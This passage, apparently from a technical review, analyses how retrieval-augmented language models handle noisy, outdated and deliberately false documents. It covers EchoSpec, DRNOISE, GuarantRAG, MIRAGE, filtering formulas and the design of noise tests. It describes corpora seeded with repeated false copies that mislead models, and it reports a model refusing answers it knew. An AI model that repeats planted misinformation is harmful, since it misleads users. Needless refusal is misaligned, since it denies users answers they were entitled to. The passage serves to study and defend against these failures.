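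Figures from *EchoSpec* show how it works, if finding the original source counts as finding a refutation. With eight false copies in the collection, Qwen2.5-7B found the original source for 20.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. When it found the source, it gave the false answer 30.8% of the time, and when it didn't, 69.7% of the time:

d = (1 − 0.201) × 0.697 + 0.201 × 0.308 ≈ 0.62

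This agrees well with the 61% that Yang and colleagues report. If the model had always rejected the false claim after finding the source, d would have fallen only to about 56%, because the model rarely found the source. If it had always found the source but used it no better than before, d would have fallen to about 31%. These estimates assume that the other rates would stay the same, but they might not, because the questions on which the model found the source may have been easier.

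A check on passages already in the prompt can lower δ1, but it can't raise r unless it leads to another search. With all the records in the prompt, r is 1 and the formula reduces to d = δ1, so GPT-5.4's 8.0% estimates δ1 under very good conditions. The 10 false answers in 16 attempts with a complete chain suggest that δ1 is much higher when the model has to collect the evidence itself. δ1 therefore probably depends on both the model and how it gets the evidence.

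### How a small chance of stopping adds up

Refuting a false article often takes several searches. Suppose Orison fails the test because one shipment was late. The agent might have to find Orison's vendor code, then the shipments listed under that code, and then their arrival times. Nothing it reads before the third search contradicts the article.

The paper models this with an agent that needs m stages to reach a refutation. At each stage, it stops with probability s and gives the false answer. If it completes all the stages, it always rejects the false answer and gives the right one. The chance of completing them is (1 − s)^m, so the chance of a false answer is:

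d = 1 − (1 − s)^m

With three stages and a 20% chance of stopping at each, the agent reaches the refutation with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. It therefore gives the false answer 48.8% of the time, even though it never ignores a refutation it has found. The risk rises quickly with the number of stages:

| Chance of stopping at each stage | One stage | Three stages | Six stages |
|---|---|---|---|
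| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 27.1% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 48.8% | 73.8% |

Allowing more searches doesn't help this agent, because it stops before using all the searches it is allowed. Searches that find nothing new give it more chances to stop. When only half of its searches make progress, the three-stage agent with a 20% chance of stopping gives the false answer about 70% of the time, even with unlimited searches.

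The same agent can score 100% in the clean condition if it never stops early when no document offers a ready answer. An agent can therefore score perfectly on a clean collection and still give a false answer in nearly half of the noisy cases. This shows that such an agent is possible, but the paper doesn't claim that GPT-5.4 works this way. GPT-5.4 failed on Rook Machining even after it had found the late shipment, which doesn't fit an agent that always uses a refutation.

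The timing results in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* are consistent with the stopping model. The share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion was 40.5% when misleading documents entered before the research began, 44.2% when they entered midway, and 85.5% when they entered just before the agent wrote its report. Agents that received the documents late had little opportunity to find contradicting evidence. But those documents were also the last thing the agents read, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

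If agents mostly fail to reach a refutation, training them to keep searching makes sense. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which an agent looks past the false copies and searches for the intermediate facts. They then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers and a bonus for finding the original source. With eight false copies, conditional deference fell from 58.8% to 28.9%, and the share of attempts that found the source rose from 7.1% to 25.8%. Accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 16.7%, so the trained agent often avoided the false answer without finding the right one.

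## Using prior knowledge and agreement between documents when evidence may be wrong

In *DRNOISE*, the collection always contained the true records, so an agent could refute the false summary by searching further. Other collections contain a false document and nothing that contradicts it. The model can then check the document only against its parametric knowledge, and there are good arguments both for and against letting it do so.

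### Two conflicts that look alike

Suppose the search returns only passage E, the travel blog that dates the Tessary Bridge to 1926, but the model learned in training that the bridge opened in 1934. A model that answers only from its prompt gives 1926, which is wrong. Now suppose a user asks for the bridge's speed limit, which the model learned was 50 km/h, and the search returns a notice that lowered it to 30 last month. A model that answers from its training gives 50, which is also wrong. In both cases a single document contradicts what the model learned, so always using the document or always using the training gets one of the answers wrong.

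The best argument for strict grounding is that people add retrieval to a model because its memory is incomplete and out of date. A model can't detect from memory alone that a fact has changed since its training, so when a recent document conflicts with its memory, the document is often supplying the newer information that retrieval was added to provide. Strict grounding also makes errors easier to fix. An operator who finds the travel blog in the collection can delete it and fix every later answer, but can't correct a false memory so simply.

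The best argument against restricting a model to retrieved passages is that it can't use what it already knows, so a bad search can make it less accurate than no search. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured this with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The model answered 37 questions, mostly about famous subjects. It got 77.6% right when given three passages per question and told to use only those, and 83.7% right when given no passages and allowed to use its own knowledge. When all three passages were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer every time, even though it knew most of the answers.

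Fasolino then altered some of the retrieved passages so that they stated something false. The first column of results below covers only questions that the model had answered correctly from unaltered passages, and the other two cover all attempts:

| Altered passages | Correct answers lost | Answers repeating an altered detail | Answers that declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
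| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

When one of the three passages was altered, the model lost over a third of its correct answers. In many of those cases it refused to answer rather than giving a false answer. The rows contain different mixes of questions because some passages had nothing suitable to alter. The 72.0% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 51.5% to 92.0%.

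The study did not test any safeguards. Fasolino recommended retrieving more passages from more varied sources in an earlier version, but withdrew that advice as unsupported. The results do weigh against one simple safeguard, treating a rise in refusals as a warning of tampering. Irrelevant passages also caused refusals, and more than half of the answers that repeated an altered detail were also noncommittal.

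Famous subjects favour memory, of course. On a company's internal files, a model without passages would know almost nothing.

A little probability shows what the choice depends on. Let a be the chance that the model's memory is right on this kind of question and b the chance that the document is right. If their errors are independent, then:

chance that only the document is right = b(1 − a)

chance that only the memory is right = a(1 − b)

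The first is larger whenever b is greater than a, so the model should follow whichever source is more reliable for the question. An opening year never changes, so a stays high if the model learned it well, and b is low for an unsourced blog. A speed limit can change, so a falls with time, and b is high for an official notice. To make this comparison, a model needs some estimate of both numbers. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), a small test of two models, found signs that the models relied on retrieved text even when it conflicted with what they knew, which suggests that models don't make the comparison by default.

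### Stating a belief before weighing the documents

Prior-guided reasoning tries to make the comparison explicit by having the model write down what it already believes, called its prior, before it reasons over the documents. BrPr, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the 2026 ACL conference, trains models to do this with reinforcement learning.

For the opening year, the model might write:

- Prior: 1934, fairly confident. Opening years don't change.
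- Passage E: 1926, from a travel blog that gives no source.
- Answer: 1934, from memory. The only document found disagrees.

For the speed limit, it might write:

- Prior: 50 km/h, fairly confident, but limits change.
- Notice from last month: 30 km/h.
- Answer: 30 km/h, from the notice.

Whatever the exact reward, this kind of training has to include both conflicts where the documents are right and conflicts where the model's prior knowledge is right. With only one kind, the model can earn full reward by always trusting the same source, so the training doesn't reward it for judging which source to trust.

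Writing the prior down is also risky because a written conclusion is hard to overturn, as Li, Shi and Li found with outdated reasoning traces. A written prior could be especially hard to overturn because it always matches what the model remembers. In their tests, labelling the old trace as possibly wrong and letting the model reason afresh worked much better, so it is probably safest to label the prior similarly and let the model reason again after stating it.

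Prior-guided reasoning is best described as partly grounded. The stated prior fails both tests for grounded verification, since a reader can't trace "1934, fairly confident" back to the prompt, and editing passage E shouldn't change it. The steps after it can be grounded, because a reader can check what the blog states and whether it gives a source. Labeling the prior is also an improvement over free-form reasoning, which could mention 1934 without revealing that it came from memory.

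This only works if the label is accurate. If the passages are in the prompt when the model gives its prior answer, they may influence that answer. A model that has just read "1926" might label that date as prior knowledge, which would then seem to confirm the blog. Asking for the prior in a separate call, without any documents, avoids this problem.

### How GuarantRAG merges two answers

GuarantRAG, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, makes such a separate call. It uses the result mainly as a guide to how an answer should be organised, and takes the facts from the documents. The procedure has five steps:

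1. A small model decides whether the question needs documents, for instance because it concerns recent events or obscure facts. If not, the main model answers directly.
2. The main model answers without documents. This is the Inner-Answer.
3. A second copy of the model, trained to prefer documents to memory, writes a Refer-Answer from the retrieved passages.
4. Another model cuts the Refer-Answer into segments that each contain one fact.
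5. The main model writes the final answer. For every token, the program finds the segment closest in meaning to the sentence in progress and nudges the model towards it.

The nudge in the last step, which the paper calls joint decoding, works on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token:

new state = old state + γ × (numbers representing the closest segment)

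A larger γ gives the evidence more weight. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of closed commercial models can only approximate it with extra prompts.

Training for the third step uses direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred text is the retrieved document, and the rejected text is the model's own Inner-Answer, even though Zhao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Inner-Answer is sometimes correct. Two further penalties discourage a Refer-Answer that is longer than the Inner-Answer or that drifts away from the question.

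On questions of fact, GuarantRAG therefore favours the retrieved documents over the model's prior knowledge. It should handle the speed limit well, because the Refer-Answer is 30 and the merging step pushes the final answer towards it. When the travel blog is the only document available, the same step favours the Refer-Answer of 1926 over the Inner-Answer of 1934. The system produces both answers but never estimates which is more likely to be right.

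### What GuarantRAG's scores measure

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen3 on five datasets: Natural Questions, TruthfulQA, Wizard of Wikipedia, HotpotQA and ELI5. The score in this table is an average of five measures of similarity to a reference answer. P-RAG is the strongest of the competing methods.

| Model and measure | No documents | Standard RAG | P-RAG | GuarantRAG |
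|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, score | 54.8 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, hallucination | 38.2% | 32.6% | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, score | 57.3 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, hallucination | 35.8% | 30.4% | 20.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-14B thinking, score | 59.5 | 64.0 | 73.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B thinking, hallucination | 32.9% | 34.7% | 25.6% | 18.4% |

The paper reports an average of 74.0 for GuarantRAG with Qwen3-8B, but the five dataset scores average 73.0. Its headline 12.1% gain in accuracy and 16.3% reduction in hallucination are percentage-point differences from standard RAG with the thinking model. The 12.1 comes from another table in the paper, which lists both methods about two points lower than here for what seems to be the same set-up. The gain over P-RAG is three to four points.

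Some of the five measures give generous credit for similar wording, so these scores are not percentages of correct answers. On the strictest measure, which requires the reference answer itself, GuarantRAG raised Qwen3-8B from 38.6% to 51.8% on Natural Questions. In a test of GuarantRAG's two main components on HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B's exact match was 34.5% with standard RAG, 37.1% with only the merging step, 38.2% with only the preference training, and 40.7% with both.

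The hallucination rate needs even more careful interpretation. Three annotators counted a claim as a hallucination if it contradicted the retrieved documents or didn't appear in them. By that definition, a correct "1934" from memory is a hallucination, while a false "1926" copied from the blog is not. Because the rate is defined by strict grounding, it can't show whether strict grounding makes answers truer. The noise test doesn't show this either, because the researchers added irrelevant documents but no false ones. GuarantRAG kept 90.3% of its performance when half the documents it received were irrelevant, but the researchers state that the method assumes good retrieval.

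The thinking model scored higher than the ordinary 14B model with GuarantRAG and with standard RAG, but its hallucination rate was four to five points higher with every retrieval method tested. Its longer reasoning apparently brought in more material from outside the documents. Some of it may have been true, which would explain how scores could rise too.

### How MIRAGE compares documents with each other

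A third option is to ask whether the documents agree. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, built a system that does this before the model writes anything, and that falls back on memory when the documents look unreliable. It needs no training:

1. The system retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim, recording which website it came from.
2. It pairs claims from different passages that share enough words. An entailment model labels each pair as supporting, contradicting or neither, which produces a graph of claims joined by links.
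3. For eight leading claims, it searches for corrections and disputes, and penalises a claim if the results contradict it.
4. It scores every claim and removes those that fit badly with the rest.
5. A gate decides whether to trust what remains. If it does, the model answers from the surviving claims and cites them by number. If it doesn't, the model receives no documents and answers from parametric knowledge, with an instruction to be open about uncertainty.

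The score of a claim is:

s = ln(1 + n) + 0.5t + 0.3r

Here n is the number of claims that support it, t is a preset level of trust in the website, from 0.2 for forums to 0.9 for Wikipedia, and r is how well the passage matched the question. The system then looks for the set of claims with the highest total. Each supporting link within the set adds at most one point to the total, and each contradiction subtracts at most one.

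Suppose the search finds the engineer's report, the travel blog and a county archive page that also gives 1934. With t at 0.8 and r at 0.9, the report scores 0.69 + 0.40 + 0.27 = 1.36. No other document supports the blog, so with t at 0.5 and r at 1.0, it scores 0.55. The blog also contradicts two other claims, which subtracts about two points, so removing it raises the total.

MIRAGE mainly removes contradicted claims and leaves unsupported ones in the prompt with a lower score. For example, the swimming pool's opening hours stay because they contradict nothing and have a positive score.

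The gate is also less strict than it sounds. The surviving claims must come from at least two websites, and no more than 98% of the links between them may be contradictions, but the websites don't have to agree on anything or even cover the same subject.

### Most of the gain came from avoiding bad documents

Eletter and colleagues used four sets of questions that call for long answers. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite retrieved passages so that each contained at least one factual error, and gave the models unaltered passages, a half-altered mixture or only altered ones. The scores are F1, which rises with the share of an answer's claims that a separate web search supports and with the number of supported claims, up to a limit:

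| Model | No documents | Unaltered, plain RAG | Unaltered, MIRAGE | Half altered, plain RAG | Half altered, MIRAGE | All altered, plain RAG | All altered, MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.9 | 85.3 | 87.6 | 53.9 | 83.4 | 39.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.3 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 54.4 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 41.7 | 71.9 | 25.1 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 82.2 | 84.1 | 45.1 | 74.9 | 32.7 | 72.3 |
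| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 72.1 | 78.5 | 46.6 | 75.0 | 30.9 | 71.4 |

With half of the passages altered, MIRAGE beat plain RAG by 26 to 30 points. It beat the model that received no documents, which is a fairer comparison, by three to ten points. With every passage altered, the gate blocked retrieval on all questions, so MIRAGE also answered from memory. Its remaining lead of one to four points over the no-documents model can't come from the documents. Eletter and colleagues warn that MIRAGE's fallback prompt, which is more cautious than the no-documents prompt, may contribute to this lead.

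The figures also roughly indicate when retrieval is worth the risk. For GPT-4o-mini, plain RAG scores 9.4 points higher than answering from memory when the passages are sound, and 36.0 points lower when all of them are altered. If every search returned either only sound passages or only altered ones, the two methods would score the same when about 21% of searches returned altered passages.

The models could often answer these questions from memory. With half of the passages altered, GPT-4o-mini did worse on all four datasets with each of ten other defensive methods than with no documents. MIRAGE's fallback is valuable in that situation, but for questions about a company's private records it would amount to guessing, and refusing to answer would serve the user better.

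It is also unclear how much the claim graph contributed. In a sample of 30 questions with half of the passages altered, the system kept about 41 of 50 claims on average. That may be reasonable, because an altered passage can still contain true sentences, but some false claims probably got through. With all passages altered, dropping the contradiction condition from the gate lowered GPT-4o-mini's score only from 78.0 to 74.2, while dropping the website condition lowered it to 57.3. Counting websites is an odd way to detect false statements, so the website condition may have worked partly because of how the test passages were prepared. For example, if the rewritten passages had lost their web addresses, the system would have treated them all as coming from one unknown site and blocked them regardless of their content.

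### Why agreement helps, and when it doesn't

Agreement between documents is good evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose that each of two documents has a 70% chance of giving the right year, and that an incorrect document is equally likely to give any of ten wrong years. Both are right 49% of the time, and they give the same wrong year 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.9% of the time. So when they agree, their answer is right about 98% of the time.

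If the second document copied its year from the first, they always agree, and the shared answer is right 70% of the time, no more often than the first document alone. A system that counts supporting documents would still count the copy as additional evidence.

MIRAGE would fail on the bridge question if three other websites copied the travel blog. Each of the four claims for 1926 would be supported by the other three and score 1.39 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.94, compared with 1.36 for the engineer's report. Keeping the report would also mean accepting four contradictions. Without the extra search for corrections, the system would drop the report and the archive page, leaving the gate with four websites in full agreement. The model would then answer 1926 and cite all four.

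The researchers acknowledge that MIRAGE may treat misinformation as trustworthy when several sources repeat it. Their test doesn't measure how often this happens, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote each passage separately, which tends to produce errors that don't match. *EchoSpec* included repeated errors, which misled Qwen2.5-7B on most of the questions it could otherwise answer.

Checking whether sentences agree also can't refute the false summary in *DRNOISE*. No single record there states the right answer, so a system that compares claims in pairs may find nothing that contradicts the summary.

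Many documents are neither copies nor fully independent. Two newspapers might interview different people but rely on the same press release for dates. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for such cases, which assumes normally distributed errors of equal size. If k reports have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent reports:

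k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.5, five reports are worth 1.7 independent ones and 20 are worth 1.9. The total stays below two no matter how many reports are added.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on artificial problems in which two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt included how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give.

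When the reports from each source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse. Their average squared distance from the exact probability rose by 0.044, almost exactly the increase expected from applying the rule perfectly, because the rule discards good evidence. Both models had evidently been combining the six reports nearly perfectly before they were instructed to discard four of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when reports from the same source were pure copies. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the rule and improved slightly even with independent reports.

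So the strongest of these models can weigh overlapping evidence when given the amount of overlap. Retrieved documents rarely include that information, so a system has to infer it from dates, links and shared wording. Software can easily delete word-for-word copies, but a reworded copy is much harder to recognise, and an entailment model would label it as support.

Judging the source along with each claim is another way to avoid counting votes. *ReliableRAG* (2026) rates both the credibility of a document and the individual facts in it, so it can retain a true fact from an unreliable document. As the share of misleading documents rose, its exact-match score on MuSiQue stayed nearly stable, while the scores of two comparison methods, CrAM and Exclusion, fell substantially. In the bridge example, such a system could give one engineer's report more weight than four websites that repeat the same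 blog, if it rated the report's credibility correctly.

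## What the cases share, and how to test a verification step under heavy noise

Researchers tested each method on its own questions, with its own models and its own kind of noise, so the published scores don't add up to a ranking. The designs are easier to compare:

| Method | What it checks | When | Which model checks | Is the answer tied to text? | Noise in the tests | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
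| RARE | Which text is useful | While reasoning | The answering model | It copies or paraphrases text, but the answer may not depend on it | Random documents, random chat, hard negatives | Training with labelled evidence |
| Chain-of-Note | Relevance of each passage | Before answering | The answering model | Only through its notes | Mostly hard negatives, 0–100% | 12.0 seconds instead of 0.6 |
| EviNote-RAG | Evidence in search results | After a search | The answering model | Only through its notes | Whatever the search returned | Training and notes |
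| EviOmni | Useful parts of passages | Before answering | A trained extractor | Only through the extract | Up to eight added random passages | Training and an extra call, but a shorter final prompt |
| PAVE | A draft answer | After the draft | The answering model | To a list of facts, not to the passages | None added | 3–4 calls |
| VeriCite | Each statement | Before the final rewrite | A separate entailment model | Yes, until the final rewrite | Whatever the search returned | 7–12 calls for five passages, plus entailment checks |
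| SURE-RAG | Whether passages support a candidate answer | After the candidate answer | A small trained model | It scores the answer against each passage | Missing facts, near misses, false candidate answers | Training and one small-model run per passage |
| GRACE | Whether the evidence is sufficient | Before answering | The answering model | By a quotation | Missing evidence, distractors of varying similarity | Training |
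| Fresh reasoning | An old reasoning trace | After the evidence changes | The answering model | No | An outdated trace | About twice the tokens |
| SAFE | Each reasoning step | While reasoning | A separate trained verifier | Yes, each fact comes from a named passage | Distractors beside complete gold evidence | Training and often over ten calls |
| Prompts telling a search agent to verify | The answer, against further records | Before the final answer | The answering model | Only if the prompt requires citations | One false document per question | Any extra searches |
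| GuarantRAG | Nothing directly; it steers the answer towards retrieved facts | While answering | The answering model and a trained copy | Loosely | Irrelevant documents | Training, several calls, access to the model's internals |
| MIRAGE | Agreement between claims | Before answering | A separate entailment model | Yes, by numbered claims | No, half or all passages altered | Extra searches and many entailment checks |

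No method in the table was tested on all five problems (random distractors, hard negatives, outdated passages, false documents and missing evidence) in one experiment. Only MIRAGE and the search agents were tested on false documents mixed with true ones. Only the Chain-of-Note experiments covered the whole range from 0% to 100% noise. A good result for one method is therefore weak evidence about how it would perform under the noise used to test another.

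The methods that use less compute also tend to use the same model to record and judge the evidence. VeriCite, SURE-RAG and SAFE use a separate model to compare statements with the original passages. This can catch errors in the recorded evidence but needs more model calls, more training or both.

### Why one verification prompt failed and another helped

Li and colleagues found that telling Qwen3-14B to check an outdated reasoning trace didn't help, while in *DRNOISE* a similar instruction raised GPT-5.4's correct answers under noise from 12 to 28 out of 100. These results are compatible because an instruction can only affect what the model does after reading it. GPT-5.4 could still look for more records. Qwen3-14B's old conclusion was already in its thinking space, which the prompt had closed, so the model went straight to a short answer.

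The wording probably did not cause Qwen3-14B's failure. When Li and colleagues had the model reason afresh, their prompt also told it to recheck the old trace against the evidence, and this time it followed the evidence in 86.6% of the conflicts. The rate was 89.8% when the current evidence was the true version and 83.4% when it was the edited one.

Fresh reasoning moved the old trace out of the thinking space and gave the model room to write new reasoning. The separate answer call, which moved the trace but allowed no new reasoning, raised the rate from 14.1% to 60.1%. Moving the trace and putting the evidence after it may therefore account for roughly 46 points of the improvement, and new reasoning for another 26. This split is approximate because the prompts also differed in other ways.

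It is unclear how much the instruction adds when a model is able to act on it. Li and colleagues didn't test fresh reasoning without the request to recheck. *DRNOISE* makes that comparison for a search agent, and the gain was 16 questions in 100. Some of that gain may be luck, since the baseline run scored 12, below GPT-5.4's average of 15.7 over three runs. Having the evidence mattered more than the instruction. With every record in its prompt and no request to verify, GPT-5.4 answered 91 questions correctly despite the false document.

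The two experiments also used different models and tasks. Researchers could separate the effect of the instruction from that of room to reason or search by testing one model with and without each. Until then, the safest approach is to give the instruction before the model reaches a conclusion, and then let it write or search.

### When filtering helps

Another option is to remove suspect passages before the model reads them. This helps if it removes distractors and hurts if it removes the gold evidence. Let r be the probability that the filter keeps the gold evidence, A the model's accuracy when the filter keeps it, and B its accuracy when the filter loses it. Then:

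accuracy with the filter = rA + (1 − r)B

Filtering is worthwhile if this is higher than U, the accuracy with no filter:

rA + (1 − r)B > U

r(A − B) > U − B

r > (U − B) / (A − B)

With the invented values A = 0.85, B = 0.15 and U = 0.60, filtering improves accuracy only if the filter keeps the gold evidence with a probability r above 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. At r = 0.90, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, which is 18 points better than not filtering. At r = 0.50, accuracy is 0.50, which is 10 points worse.

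The formula assumes that the search found the gold evidence, and that the filter either keeps all of it or loses it. If a question needs two passages and the filter keeps each one independently, it must keep each with a probability above 0.80, because 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. With four passages, that probability must be above 0.90. The formula also assumes that the filter is equally likely to lose the evidence for easy and hard questions. If it mostly loses evidence for questions the model would have got wrong anyway, filtering does less harm than the formula predicts. Finally, the formula counts a refusal as an error, although refusing is often the best response once the evidence is gone.

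The experiments by Li and colleagues provide real values for a rough estimate. They measured exact match with all passages, with only gold evidence and with only distractors:

| Model and dataset | All passages (U) | Gold only (A) | Distractors only (B) | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 29.6 | 44.6 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 35.9 | 48.3 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 37.2 | 49.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
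| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 48.0 | 54.0 | 8.6 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 53.2 | 56.0 | 10.4 | 0.94 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 58.6 | 62.1 | 7.7 | 0.94 |

On HotpotQA, where distractors lower these models' scores by only three to six points, a filter has to be nearly perfect to be worth using. The better a model handles noise, the less filtering can help and the more a lost passage matters. These thresholds are for an ideal filter that removes every distractor whenever it keeps the gold evidence. A real filter would leave some distractors in, so its A would be lower and its threshold higher.

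Labelling passages is less drastic than deleting them. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini turned each retrieved document into a short record with a relevance label, a summary, any useful evidence and a confidence score. The system kept the records labelled irrelevant, and discarding them lowered exact match on 2Wiki from 50.8% to 47.1%. However, the system also uses irrelevant records to steer its next search, so the benefit may come from better searching rather than better reading of the retrieved documents.

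### How researchers add noise

In two studies from 2026, "30% noise" means very different things. Dong and colleagues added random documents to the five that their search had found, until the added documents made up about 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. This took roughly two, five or twelve documents, so the prompt more than tripled in length at the highest setting. The original five stayed in place, so any gold evidence among them was kept. The true noise ratio is higher than the stated one if any of the original five are irrelevant. Performance fell only slightly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

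Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced passages instead. Each retrieved passage had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being swapped for a random one. This keeps the number of passages constant but can remove the gold evidence. The model was FLAN-T5-base, a small and old one, and the test used 500 SQuAD questions:

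| Chance of replacement | Searches that kept a passage from the right source | F1 | F1 divided by that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.1% | 54.8 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 48.5 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 44.2 | 0.79 |

The last column barely changes. F1 fell by about a fifth, and so did the share of searches that kept a passage from the right source. The drop in F1 is therefore about what one would expect from losing evidence alone, and there is little sign that the random passages confused the model. A verification step could have led the model to decline to answer most of the affected questions, but not to answer them correctly, because the evidence was missing.

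Both studies used random noise, which can hide large differences between models. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, compared three levels. Weak noise concerns unrelated things, moderate noise concerns close relatives of the thing in question, and hard noise gives general information about the wider category, which may conflict with the specific fact. They held the number of noise documents at five and changed only the mixture. These are the percentages correct on the Chinese version of the test:

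| Model | Five weak | Three weak, two moderate | One weak, four moderate | One weak, three moderate, one hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.6 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.6 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 92.9 |

The three models are practically tied under weak noise, but the largest leads the smallest by 12 points on the hardest mixture. A researcher who tested only with random distractors would have concluded that model size made no difference, and might also have found no errors for a verification step to fix.

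The English version shows a smaller effect. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 89.0% to 84.7%, and Qwen2.5-32B scored lower than the 7B model in every mixture. Tan and colleagues note that larger models sometimes paraphrase a passage and drop details, such as the day in a date, while smaller ones copy it word for word. So a test of filtering can partly measure how models phrase their answers.

Random distractors still belong in a test, because a few models handle them worse than hard negatives. On MultihopRAG, Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-0528's score dropped from 70.0 to 41.0 with random documents, but only to 63.3 with hard negatives.

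### A test that changes one thing at a time

A better test would ask the same questions at noise ratios of 0%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 100%. Adding distractors also lengthens the prompt, which can do harm of its own, so the test has to fill the unused space. For a question that needs one gold passage, and passages of equal length, the design could look like this:

| Noise ratio | Gold passages | Distractors | Padding, in passage lengths |
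|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 80% | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| 95% | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The padding is neutral text, such as formatting instructions, that the prompt labels as filler, not as a search result. It isn't perfectly harmless, so the test should also include the gold passage with no padding. The difference between that version and the 0% version is the effect of length alone.

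Muthyam's results show why prompt length matters. With no added noise, retrieving five passages instead of three made the prompt more likely to contain the answer, yet average F1 fell from 54.0 to 42.6. The program cut prompts at 512 tokens and put the question after the passages, so it may sometimes have cut off the question itself. Dividing the texts into 80-token pieces also removed 23 of the 500 answers before any search. Researchers should confirm that each gold passage still contains its answer.

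The ratios should be calculated separately for each type of noise, because a combined score can hide a failure on one type. False documents need the most care. If 19 passages date the Tessary Bridge to 1926, one dates it to 1934 and nothing shows which date is correct, then a model that answers 1934 is probably relying on memory or luck. A useful rule from *DRNOISE* counts a document as misleading only if the true records contradict it about the same people or things, in the same period and under the same conditions. The test's description should also say whether the false documents repeat one error or contain different errors, because these are different problems.

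At every ratio, the verification step should compete with four alternatives:

- **Direct answering** shows what the model achieves from the same passages without a check.
- **Free-form reasoning of equal token cost** shows whether checking against the text helps more than simply writing more. The count should include every call, note and failed attempt.
- **No retrieval** shows what the model already knows. If the check scores lower than this, the user would have been better off without the documents.
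- **Gold evidence only** shows the best result to expect from perfect filtering.

The test should measure accuracy, the share of answers that the cited text supports, and how often the model abstains. Support needs a separate score because an answer can be correct even when the cited text doesn't support it. The test should report abstention at each noise ratio, since abstaining is usually right at 100% noise and usually wrong at 0%. Comparing selective accuracy at equal coverage prevents a method from scoring higher just by answering fewer questions. The test should also record input and output tokens, model calls and waiting time.

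The report of such a test should also describe the order of the prompt and the software around the model. Prompt order strongly affected the models that Li and colleagues tested. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7% in one agent program and from 70.0% to 22.0% in another, MiroFlow.

### Changing the decisive fact

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model used the passages, so the test should include an evidence swap, which applies the editing test to every question. Researchers would change the decisive fact, rerun the whole procedure and count how often a correct answer changes to the new value. As a control, they could change an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the month in passage A, and check that the model still gives the same opening year for the bridge.

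Good swaps are hard to make. Li and colleagues began with 1,612 suitable HotpotQA questions, of which 1,246 had a short answer that appeared only in the gold passages. Of the edited versions, 942 passed the automatic checks for traces of the old answer, and 683 pairs remained for the experiment after the language-model check.

Tan and colleagues avoid much of this work by writing documents with a blank where the decisive fact belongs, which they can fill with different values. They ran each question with three values. Qwen2.5 models of various sizes got around 30% of the questions right with some values and wrong with others. With only one value, each of those questions would have counted as a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the value used, so it is worth trying several.

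The test also has to score the final answer. Qiu and colleagues compared the probability of "supported" that SURE-RAG gave to complete evidence with the probability it gave to damaged evidence, and counted any drop as a success. The probability dropped every time a necessary fact was missing, but the average drop was 0.42, compared with 0.80 when all the evidence was irrelevant. A drop from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as a success, but a system that answers whenever the probability is above 0.70 would still answer.

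### Deciding whether a difference is real

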